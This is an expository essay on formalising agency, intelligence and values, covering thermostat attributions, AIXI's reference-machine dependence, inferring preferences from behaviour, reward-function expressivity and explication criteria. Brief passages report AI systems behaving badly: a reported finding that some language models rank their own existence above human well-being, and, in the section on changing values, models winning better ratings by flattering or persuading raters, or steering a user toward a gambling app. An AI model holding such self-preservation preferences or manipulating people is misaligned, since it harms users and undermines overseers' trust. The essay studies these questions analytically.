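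An attribution consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. It is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment. An observer could say that a thermostat believes the switch warms the room and wants the room to reach 20°C. But she could also say that it believes the switch cools the room and wants to get away from 20°C, to 10°C or 30°C. With that belief and goal, it would still turn the switch on in a cold room and off in a warm one. The second attribution is wrong about the heater, but McGregor and colleagues ignore the real environment and allow for systems that believe they are somewhere quite different.

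McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some permissible attribution of a goal and beliefs, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, there is also an attribution for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer can always say that the system believes it will lose every chance of success if it ever acts differently. They call this a kind of "no-go theorem", because it means that being optimal for some goal and some beliefs does not distinguish agents from other deterministic systems. Shah made a similar point about preferences with a trivial utility function.

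Attributed beliefs can also differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It can't tell which room it is in. Action A can bring a second success in X, but only action B can bring success in Y. The system needs only one success, so it should take B. It then behaves as if it were sure that it is in Y, although the odds are nine to one that it is in X. An observer can account for this behaviour by attributing either beliefs that always assume no success so far, or ordinary beliefs in a slightly different environment where success can happen only once.

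Looking inside the system doesn't remove all this freedom. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) attribute beliefs and actions to a machine's internal states. They show that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences something hidden. So we might still be able to interpret the thermostat as acting after cutting its wire to the heater.

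| | Is the thermostat an agent? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | In some frames | Boundary, variables, and what counts as a goal and as adaptation |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not by itself, but it is with its designers | Variables, and whether to include the design process |
| McGregor and colleagues | We can always describe it as if it were | Which permissible description we choose |

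The framework of McGregor and colleagues allows trivial attributions and cannot yet rank them below more useful ones. One trivial attribution is the belief that any deviation would be fatal, which, like the trivial utility function, is uninformative unless we already know what the system does. McGregor and colleagues call the lack of a ranking a crucial gap, because Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that part of the answer lies in limits on memory and computing power.

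They don't beg the question against someone who denies that thermostats are agents, because they never claim that thermostats are. For the same reason, nobody can use their theorem to show that a particular AI system really has goals. Kenton and colleagues make a riskier claim. Their definition excludes the finished thermostat and the rock, and it would exclude a mouse that kept turning right even after the cheese had moved.

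### Measuring intelligence

Before any of this work, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure how intelligent an agent is. They took the boundary for granted, as Hutter had with AIXI, and defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent's only goal is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Their formula is:

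Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an agent gets most of its score from simple environments. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, just as people get marks on intelligence tests for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

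They argued that by this measure the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue is excellent in one complicated environment and useless elsewhere, while the simple program does moderately well in many. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

As with Solomonoff induction, someone has to choose the reference machine that the programs run on. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two environments, a maze and a game of chess. One agent gets full reward in the maze and none at chess, and the other does the reverse.

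| | Program length for maze | Program length for chess | Maze solver's score | Chess player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second machine | 5 bits | 2 bits | 1/32 | 1/4 |

The agents are the same in both rows, but the ranking reverses.

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine but thought that the choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate another if we add a fixed program to its input, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which they said is small for reasonable machines. But if the imitation program is 100 bits long, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The reference machine is therefore a free parameter, although Legg and Hutter had rejected one way of comparing early and late rewards because they wanted a single definition of intelligence without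 free parameters.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of machine. They used a construction much like the trivial attribution for the thermostat. For any rule that a program could follow, such as "do nothing", we can choose a machine that makes AIXI give about 99 per cent of its belief to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the rule, but never gives any reward again once AIXI breaks it. The other 1 per cent goes to whatever AIXI would have believed on an ordinary machine. On a scale from 0 to 1, breaking the rule then has an expected value of less than 0.01. AIXI follows the rule as long as doing so has a higher expected value than that, so it never tests its belief about the punishment and never finds out that the belief is groundless.

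Leike and Hutter drew three conclusions about the ranking of agents:

- An AIXI that uses one machine can score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses another.
- For any AIXI, some machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever.
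- Any computable way of behaving comes as close as we like to the top score on some machine. "Do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy.

Predicting a sequence doesn't raise the same problem. Solomonoff induction receives the next item whatever it predicted, so it can correct a bad starting point, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. This guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to an agent, which sees only the results of what it does. If its initial beliefs discourage it from exploring, it may never correct them.

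Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and the machines are plainly contrived, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller had looked for one by asking how easily different machines can imitate each other, but found that his method gives no answer. We could instead require that a machine and a reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, but someone has to choose the reference machine, and the requirement may not exclude much. If we set the threshold at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the machine that makes AIXI afraid to act needs only 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate that one, the program has to contain the rule that AIXI must follow, which can be as short as "do nothing".

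Another way to remove the dependence on the machine is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. It does this by taking actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, so it lacks the caution that most people would want from an intelligent agent. It could also meet this standard by walking into an inescapable trap, where even the best policy gets very little reward. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that the standard is a good measure of success.

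Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". That is true of the formula when the machine is not specified, but their theorems do not show that ordinary programming languages give absurd rankings. No everyday language makes a world that punishes every deviation from one rule much easier to describe than the same world without the punishment. Deep Blue would probably rank below the simple learner in most everyday languages. When two agents are good at different things, as the maze solver and the chess player are, the choice of language may determine which counts as more intelligent, and someone who disagrees with the result can reasonably ask why that language was the right one.

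## Can values be inferred from behaviour without assuming what they are?

Many AI researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching them, so that nobody has to write the values down. Behaviour alone is not enough for this, because any set of values fits any behaviour if we suppose that the person chooses badly enough. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how people choose. They can do this without assuming what people value, and some of these assumptions are easy to accept. But researchers also have to decide what form values can take and which values count when a person's values change, and these decisions can determine what the machine does.

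### Tea or coffee

Every morning a café offers Mira tea or coffee, and she takes tea. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for a reward function that would explain choices like this. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the agent is meant to maximise the total. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, pointed out that we also need a "planner", a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the behaviour, then:

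p(R) = π

We see only π, and have to work out both p and R. At least three pairs fit Mira:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

We could replace the two zeros in the last row with any numbers, because the planner ignores them. This is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

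Watching Mira for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if we know what she would do in every situation. The other ambiguities researchers knew of are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change what is best for her, and if we knew that she always chose optimally, we could learn more by watching her in different environments.

Suppose a robot has to pour Mira either tea or coffee. One is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, but the robot has no idea which is which. If it always pours tea, she may lose 2 compared with getting the drink she likes, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average instead of 1, so she loses 1 whichever drink she likes. No policy guarantees a smaller loss, because if the robot pours tea with probability q, she loses 2q on average if she likes coffee and 2(1 − q) if she likes tea, and one of these is always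 at least 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, which is that whatever a machine does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them, much as Legg and Hutter did for environments.

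If a pair fits Mira, we can run the planner on the reward function and get everything she does. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. But some crude pairs add almost nothing to that description:

- Every reward is 0, and the planner simply does what Mira does.
- Mira gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the highest immediate reward. (Shah's utility function for the twitching robot works the same way.)
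- Mira gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are all about as short as a pair can be, but none of them is useful to someone who wants to help Mira. The first two imply that she has never made a mistake, and the last implies that everything she has done was a mistake.

Suppose someone finds the correct account of Mira, with her real tastes and real weaknesses. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. This new account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether Mira mostly gets what she wants or mostly gets what she most wants to avoid.

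Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is longer than the crude ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A full account of someone's irrationality would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The argument about changing signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

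It depends on the programming language, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations like changing a sign take little code. This restriction seems fair, because nobody could design a language that favoured the correct account of Mira without already knowing what she values.

### Assuming that people mostly know what they are doing

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that we can't get from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's claim that we can't derive how things ought to be solely from how they are. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

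The most common assumption in machine learning is called Boltzmann rationality. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, it makes the probability of a choice c proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the expected utility of c and β measures how rational the person is. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she becomes more and more likely to choose the best option.

Suppose Mira chooses tea over coffee on three mornings out of four. Tea is three times as likely as coffee, so β × (u(tea) − u(coffee)) = ln 3, which is about 1.1. This is true if β is 1 and tea is better for her by 1.1, but also if β is −1 and coffee is better by 1.1, in which case she tends to choose the worse drink. Researchers require β to be zero or more, which rules out the second reading.

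A sceptic could ask how anyone knows that β is positive, since we already assume it whenever we judge that people got what they wanted. But assuming this doesn't settle whether Mira prefers tea. Someone who suspects that she secretly prefers coffee can accept that people usually choose what they like, and look for a special reason why she doesn't. The assumption begs the question only against a sceptic who doubts that anyone's choices reflect their wishes, much as Moore's proof did against someone who doubted the external world.

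The formula's assumption that every mistake is random is easier to doubt. If a smoker who wants to stop still lights up every evening, the formula implies that she strongly prefers smoking. It also interprets consistent choices as strong preferences. If Mira takes eleven dollars over ten 999 times out of 1,000, the difference in utility is ln 999 ≈ 6.9 when β is 1. This implies that the extra dollar matters to her about six times as much as having tea rather than coffee, although she may just find it easy to see that eleven is more than ten.

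One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to build known biases into the planner, but any bias the researchers miss will distort the result. Shah and others suggested learning people's biases together with their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that without some limit on which mistakes people can make, their behaviour could again be read as the opposite of what they want. It recommends starting from "resource rationality", the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which gives a reason to expect some mistakes and not others. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what promotes evolutionary fitness.

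Another possibility is to examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests he may have the one hand that beats it. She calls. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she is judging by Bob's manner, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The call is the same either way, but if we could read her algorithm, we would see which estimate she used.

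That works only if we know which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Identifying that part therefore takes another bridge assumption. We could test it by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting what she does would again require assumptions about people.

### What a reward function can express

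Even with the right planner, we would still be assuming that Mira's values can be written as a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

If a goal is just a way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, we can simply reward the actions that fit it. The hypothesis becomes more interesting if goals are preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, considered preferences between histories of what an agent observes and does, and between lotteries over these histories. They proved that such preferences can be expressed as a reward function exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, "temporal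 γ-indifference", concerns what happens when we put the same experience t in front of two histories A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires that:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An experience at the start can reduce the difference between two futures or leave it the same, but it can't reverse which is better. When all five axioms hold, we can calculate the utility of a history h one step at a time, using a reward r(t) for each step:

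u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Suppose Mira likes variety. If she has tea today, she would rather have coffee tomorrow, and if she has coffee today, she would rather have tea tomorrow. The first preference requires u(coffee) to be greater than u(tea) and the second requires the opposite, so no reward function that depends only on the current drink can represent her preferences. We can fix this by including yesterday's drink in the description of today, so how we individuate outcomes matters here as well. If the reward can depend on her whole history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are enough by themselves to guarantee a suitable reward function, because we can set each reward equal to the amount by which the latest step raises the utility of the history so far. However, calculating those rewards requires a record of the whole history.

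Bowling and colleagues also discuss the objection that real people's choices violate the axioms. They reply that having a goal is different from how someone behaves in pursuing it. The distinction is reasonable, but it attributes all the irrationality to the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate the planner from the goal using behaviour alone.

Some goals violate the axioms without being obviously irrational. Dana's limit on the risk of killing someone is a constraint, and Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a constraint on another can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. A judge who thinks that justice and mercy can't always be compared must make up a rate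 for trading one against the other before a machine can use her values.

Bowling and colleagues say they are specifying when the reward hypothesis holds rather than simply affirming it, so their theorem doesn't beg the question against the judge. An engineer would beg the question if he told her that a reward function can express any goal and then treated her refusal to give an exchange rate as a failure to say what she wants.

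### Comparing seventeen ways to write a goal

Engineers can use other formalisms. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them. They counted one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled all 289 ordered pairs. These everyday examples illustrate some of the limits they proved:

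| Way of writing a goal | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|
| Total reward, with later rewards discounted at a fixed rate | Press the button at least once, no matter when |
| Average reward in the long run | Keep one promise tomorrow |
| A statement that a history makes true or false | Rank three plans with certain results from best to worst |
| The expected value of a whole history | Give a clinic at least an even chance of staying open, and ignore anything beyond that |

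The button example relies on a sudden jump in the probability that the button is ever pressed. An agent with any fixed daily chance of pressing it, however small, will almost certainly do so eventually, while an agent with no chance never will. A policy's total discounted reward changes only gradually as the daily chance falls to zero, so it can't be higher for the first agent than for the second unless it also depends on how soon the button is pressed.

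Suppose three plans give the clinic a 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of staying open. If staying open is worth v, the plans are worth 0.4v, 0.6v and 0.8v. The donor is indifferent between the last two, so v must be 0. But then the first plan would be just as good as the others, and she doesn't think it is.

Some of the formalisms can express nearly everything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these in general. The most permissive can express any ranking of policies because it lists the ranking directly, but whoever writes the list has to know the ranking already. Subramani and colleagues don't recommend one formalism for all purposes, and they leave open whether goals that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are reasonable.

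Their comparison defines a goal as a complete and transitive ranking of policies, so none of the 17 formalisms, as defined there, can express a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album. Even an engineer who chose carefully among them would therefore be assuming that any two policies can be compared.

### When values change

All of this assumes that a person has one set of values to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics to people whose reward functions change, sometimes because of what the machine does.

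Suppose Tess plays the violin in the evenings. She values an evening with the violin at 1 and an evening on a gambling app at 0. Her AI assistant can leave her alone, or it can steer her towards the app. After one evening of being steered, she values the violin at 0 and the app at 3. Over ten evenings, the two policies score as follows:

| Values used for scoring | Leave her alone | Steer her to the app |
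|---|---|---|
| The ones she starts with | 10 | 0 |
| The ones she ends with | 10 | 30 |
| The ones she has each evening | 10 | 27 |

The influence is ruled out when scored by Tess's initial values and recommended when scored by her final values. Neither what she values now nor what she would come to value changes from row to row.

Her initial values aren't obviously the right ones. Suppose instead that Tess starts out spending every evening on the gambling app, and the assistant gets her interested in the violin. The numbers are the same, but most people would now be glad of the influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an example of their own, and conclude that the right way to score a problem sometimes can't be determined from its formal structure. Including her values in the description of the situation doesn't help either, because someone must still decide which values to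 score by.

They compare eight ways of scoring and find faults in all of them. Scoring by a person's initial values doesn't rule out influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that scored by his initial values would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there. Scoring over a short horizon prevents only some kinds of harmful influence. Looking one evening ahead would protect Tess in the first story, because by her values that night the violin is worth 1 and the app 0, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which works immediately.

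The most cautious proposal lets the machine act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of values the person could come to have. This protects Tess's violin playing, but if she starts out as a gambler, it also forbids the assistant to interest her in the violin. Carroll and colleagues admit that this rule often permits only inaction.

Developers have usually chosen which of a person's changing values to use without discussing the choice. A system that recommends videos and learns from each click roughly scores its recommendations by the viewer's values at the time. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to using their final values, and the model can get better ratings by flattering or persuading the rater. Carroll and colleagues note that these correspondences are approximate. They are still cautiously optimistic,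 because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

We can also doubt whether Tess's values have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulation as putting a person in a situation where her planner serves her badly. On that description, Tess the gambler still values the violin but can no longer act on it. Her behaviour fits this account and the account that she has new values equally well, so choosing between them also means deciding whether the assistant has wronged her.

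### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have also tried to infer the values of AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

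They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x is 1 higher than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. If the formula fits the data well, a single ranking accounts for most of the answers.

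Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent. They also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, and found them in less than 1 per cent of sets for the largest models. If the models had chosen between each pair at random, a quarter of the sets would have been circular. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and reported that some models put their own existence above human well-being.

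Part of this coherence could come from the method. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one for every pair, even if the two outcomes can't be compared. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model might be decisive only because the format forces a choice. Combining the results from both orders of the options can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option ends up at 50 per cent, the same as one that is truly indifferent. Switching the order is still good practice, since otherwise a habit of picking the first option would look like a preference for that outcome.

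A fairer test would let the model decline to choose. Researchers could also improve one outcome slightly, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, to find out whether a model that chooses each outcome 50 per cent of the time is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

The result about cycles is harder to explain away. The questions allow a model to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and small models did this more often. The study therefore did not assume its finding that a single ranking fits large models' answers quite well. Calling this ranking the model's values requires a bridge assumption. A model could also give consistent answers by predicting what a sensible person would say, and it might act quite differently when using a computer on someone's behalf. Testing this would mean comparing the model's answers with its actions, which would require a planner for language models.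 It is less obvious for them than for people that choices usually reflect wishes.

### Preferences as an approximation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that researchers have treated preferences as more basic than they are. People usually form preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. For example, Ana might prefer tending the garden to working at the food bank because she promised a friend she would. If the friend released her from the promise, she might well choose the food bank instead. A machine that had learned what a promise is could predict this change, but not from a record of her preference alone.

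The paper accepts that preference models work, and calls their success in economics "wild". The Boltzmann formula is useful because it allows for mistakes and applies to spoken instructions and comparisons as well as to actions. Even Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences from choices is often an acceptable approximation. The café can order enough tea without knowing why Mira drinks it. According to the paper, learning a reward function is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but unsuitable when a machine has to help someone with her life as a whole.

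For broader tasks, it proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate these standards. Developers would no longer have to add up everyone's preferences, as utilities are added up in Harsanyi's theorem, or decide which of Tess's reward functions is the real one. They could ask instead whether a good assistant would steer her towards a gambling app, which most people would find easier to answer. But the answer comes from what people already think about assistants and gambling. In a disputed case, someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and anyone left out has no independent reason to accept the standards the others agreed on.

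## What would make a formalisation of value or agency non-circular?

People can object to a definition of value or agency because it leaves out their view. Philosophers, logicians and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for telling good definitions from bad ones, most of which test how well the formal concept fits the ordinary one. But a definition can fit every case that people agree about and still assume an answer in the case they are arguing about. The criteria that help most with this problem either isolate the disputed premise, so that a doubter can examine it, or let something outside the theory prove it wrong.

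### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap set out his requirements for explication in "Logical Foundations of Probability" (1950). The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Before looking for it, the theorist should explain informally which sense of the word she means, giving examples of uses she intends and uses she doesn't.

Exactness requires explicit rules for using the new concept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms meet this requirement, but Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't until someone specifies the reference machine. Checking for exactness can therefore show that a theorist has left a parameter open, but not whether she has set it fairly. Worley's first statement about alignment was exact but contradicted the accompanying prose.

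Carnap thought simplicity mattered least. It is useful for choosing between two definitions that are otherwise equally good, but some of the simplest accounts of Mira's tea drinking implied that she had never made a mistake, or that everything she did was a mistake.

Carnap's similarity requirement is weak, because people only have to be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. A definition can fail this test by covering too much, as a definition of agency would if it included rocks, or by covering too little. But we can test similarity only on cases where the old concept clearly applies or clearly doesn't. For example, both scales for Ruth's well-being fit the ordinary concept, so we can't use similarity to choose between them when we add her well-being to Sam's.

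Carnap cared most about fruitfulness, meaning that a new concept should help people state many general laws or theorems. His example is the word "fish", which people once used for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis. They could have chosen a concept closer to ordinary usage, but Piscis let them say much more about the animals it covers. The trivial utility function for the twitching robot fails this requirement, because nobody can use it to predict anything. Harsanyi's framework meets it, since economists have derived many results from the framework, but those results give a prioritarian no reason to accept the premise she rejects.

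The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck think that fruitfulness should mean more than producing theorems. A formula can help people discover things by stopping them from reasoning in their usual way. In a typical study that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the future price of Bordeaux wines from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain of the previous winter. His predictions are more accurate than those based on the prices of the young wines, which depend largely on experts' tastings.

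Formulas that predict grades or prices are convincing because the actual grades and prices, which their designers don't control, can prove them wrong. A formalisation of value can't be tested this way, because people who disagree about how good an outcome is will still disagree twenty years later. A definition of agency is easier to test, since a theorist can at least check whether a system does what she would expect from the definition.

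### Changing the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that the new concept only has to serve the same purposes as the old one in the contexts where the old one caused trouble.

Whether changing the subject is a problem depends on how people use the answer. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law about inspecting fish oil applied to whale oil. The jury heard a naturalist explain that whales are not fish, but decided that the law applied anyway. This wasn't a problem for zoologists, who did not need their concept of fish to match the legislators'. Someone who redefines "well-being" and then tells people to maximise it can't dismiss Strawson's objection so easily, because her listeners care about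 well-being in the old sense. The objection is therefore a good way to find a bridge assumption, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a further problem, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formalisation has to match the informal concept, or it will be about something else. But it also has to differ from that concept, because it is useful only if it reveals something the concept did not. A referee suggested to them that this is just a trade-off, which seems closer to the truth, because a definition can match the old concept where it was clear and add answers where it was not. For value and agency, however, the unclear cases are usually the ones people are arguing about. The reason for formalising is to get new answers in those cases, but similarity to the informal concept can't test whether those answers are right.

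A theorist can partly guard against circularity by saying in advance what any good definition must do. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski required any definition of truth to imply, for every sentence, a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." In *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, Dutilh Novaes remarks that Tarski's own theory unsurprisingly passed this test, but she thinks that this was not ad hoc, because the test captured the core of the concept. People with very different theories of truth can also accept the test. By contrast, a theorist who requires any definition of "better" to rank outcomes the same way for everyone builds her conclusion into the test. Her own theory will pass, but Dana's ranking, which gives special weight to killings by Dana, will fail.

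### Trapping an informal concept

Logicians have a stricter method that works for a few concepts. Georg Kreisel introduced it in "Informal rigour and completeness proofs" (1967), and *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) notes that it still plays a role in debates about logical consequence. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains the general form. Take an informal concept I. Find an exact concept S such that anything that is S is clearly I, and another exact concept N such that anything that is I is clearly N. Then I lies between them:

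S ⊆ I ⊆ N

Knowing a sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N for a concept is usually uninformative. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but this leaves most men undecided. But if someone can prove that everything that satisfies N also satisfies S, then S, N and the original concept all cover exactly the same things.

Kreisel's example is validity, for arguments that depend only on words like "and", "not", "all" and "some". The squeeze has three steps:

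- If an argument has a proof in a standard system of logic, it is valid, because every rule of the system is clearly valid.
- If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers. "Some dogs are brown, so all dogs are brown" has one. Let "dog" mean "number below 10" and "brown" mean "even", and the premise is true while the conclusion is false.
- If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a proof. This is a theorem.

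So although the informal idea of validity seemed vague, it covers exactly the arguments that have proofs.

Some logicians would reject the first step because they think the premises of a valid argument have to be relevant to its conclusion. In the standard system, anything follows from a contradiction, so there is a proof of "It is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese." Smith replies that Kreisel had already sharpened the untutored idea of validity, which is a jumble, before squeezing it. In the sharper but still informal version, an argument is valid if no way of interpreting the words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Smith criticises the philosopher Hartry Field for claiming that Kreisel's argument captures the intuitive notion itself. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* agrees that the argument fails to single out one intuitive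 notion. In an exchange quoted in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), Timothy Chow makes the related point that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematics, and that someone still has to affirm a link between the informal concept and the exact ones.

A squeezing argument makes a built-in answer easier to detect than Carnap's requirements do, because it states the disputed link between the informal concept and its formalisation as two short claims. A relevance logician, for example, can say exactly which claim she rejects. She can also object to how the informal concept was sharpened earlier, and no theorem can settle that objection.

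Nobody seems to have produced a comparable argument for value. Suppose we try it with "better overall". Most people would grant that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and not better if it is worse for someone and better for nobody. But neither condition covers choices in which one person gains and another loses, such as whether Ruth and Sam should get 36 each or Ruth should get 100 and Sam 0. Harsanyi needed further premises about lotteries to say anything about such choices, and Diamond rejected one of them.

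Agency is no easier to formalise than value. Something that works out how its actions affect the world, and changes what it does when those effects change, is surely an agent, while something that does nothing in response to its surroundings, like a wall, surely isn't. A thermostat is somewhere between the two, and so are most of the systems people disagree about.

### When definitions agree

Computability is the best-known case in which independent definitions agreed. In the 1930s several logicians tried to define which functions of whole numbers a person could compute by following rules mechanically. Alonzo Church used rules for rewriting formulas, Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and Kurt Gödel used systems of equations. Their definitions covered the same functions. Church's thesis is the claim that these are all the functions computable in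 the informal sense.

Smith thinks the agreement supports the thesis without proving it. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) he argues that a squeezing argument can supply an informal proof, which he admits is a minority view. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* rejects his proof, and one of its authors had argued earlier that the thesis is false because human minds can do more than any Turing machine. As with validity, Smith's argument applies only after we informally sharpen the concept. We have to decide that "computable" means computable by a finite procedure in small steps, however much time and ink it takes, and not by any device the laws of physics might allow.

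Rescorla (2007), *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts Church's thesis but argues that attempts to use Turing's work to explain what "computable" means are circular. A Turing machine handles strings of symbols, so someone has to say which string stands for which number. Suppose we number every program and write each number in the ordinary way, but add a 1 at the end if the program eventually stops and a 0 if it runs forever. A machine could then find out which programs stop by reading the last digit, although Turing proved that no machine can do this with ordinary notation. The natural reason to rule out the new notation is that nobody could compute how to write the numbers, but that reason uses the concept we were trying to explain. So Turing's definition can cover exactly the right functions and still be circular as an account of what computability is.

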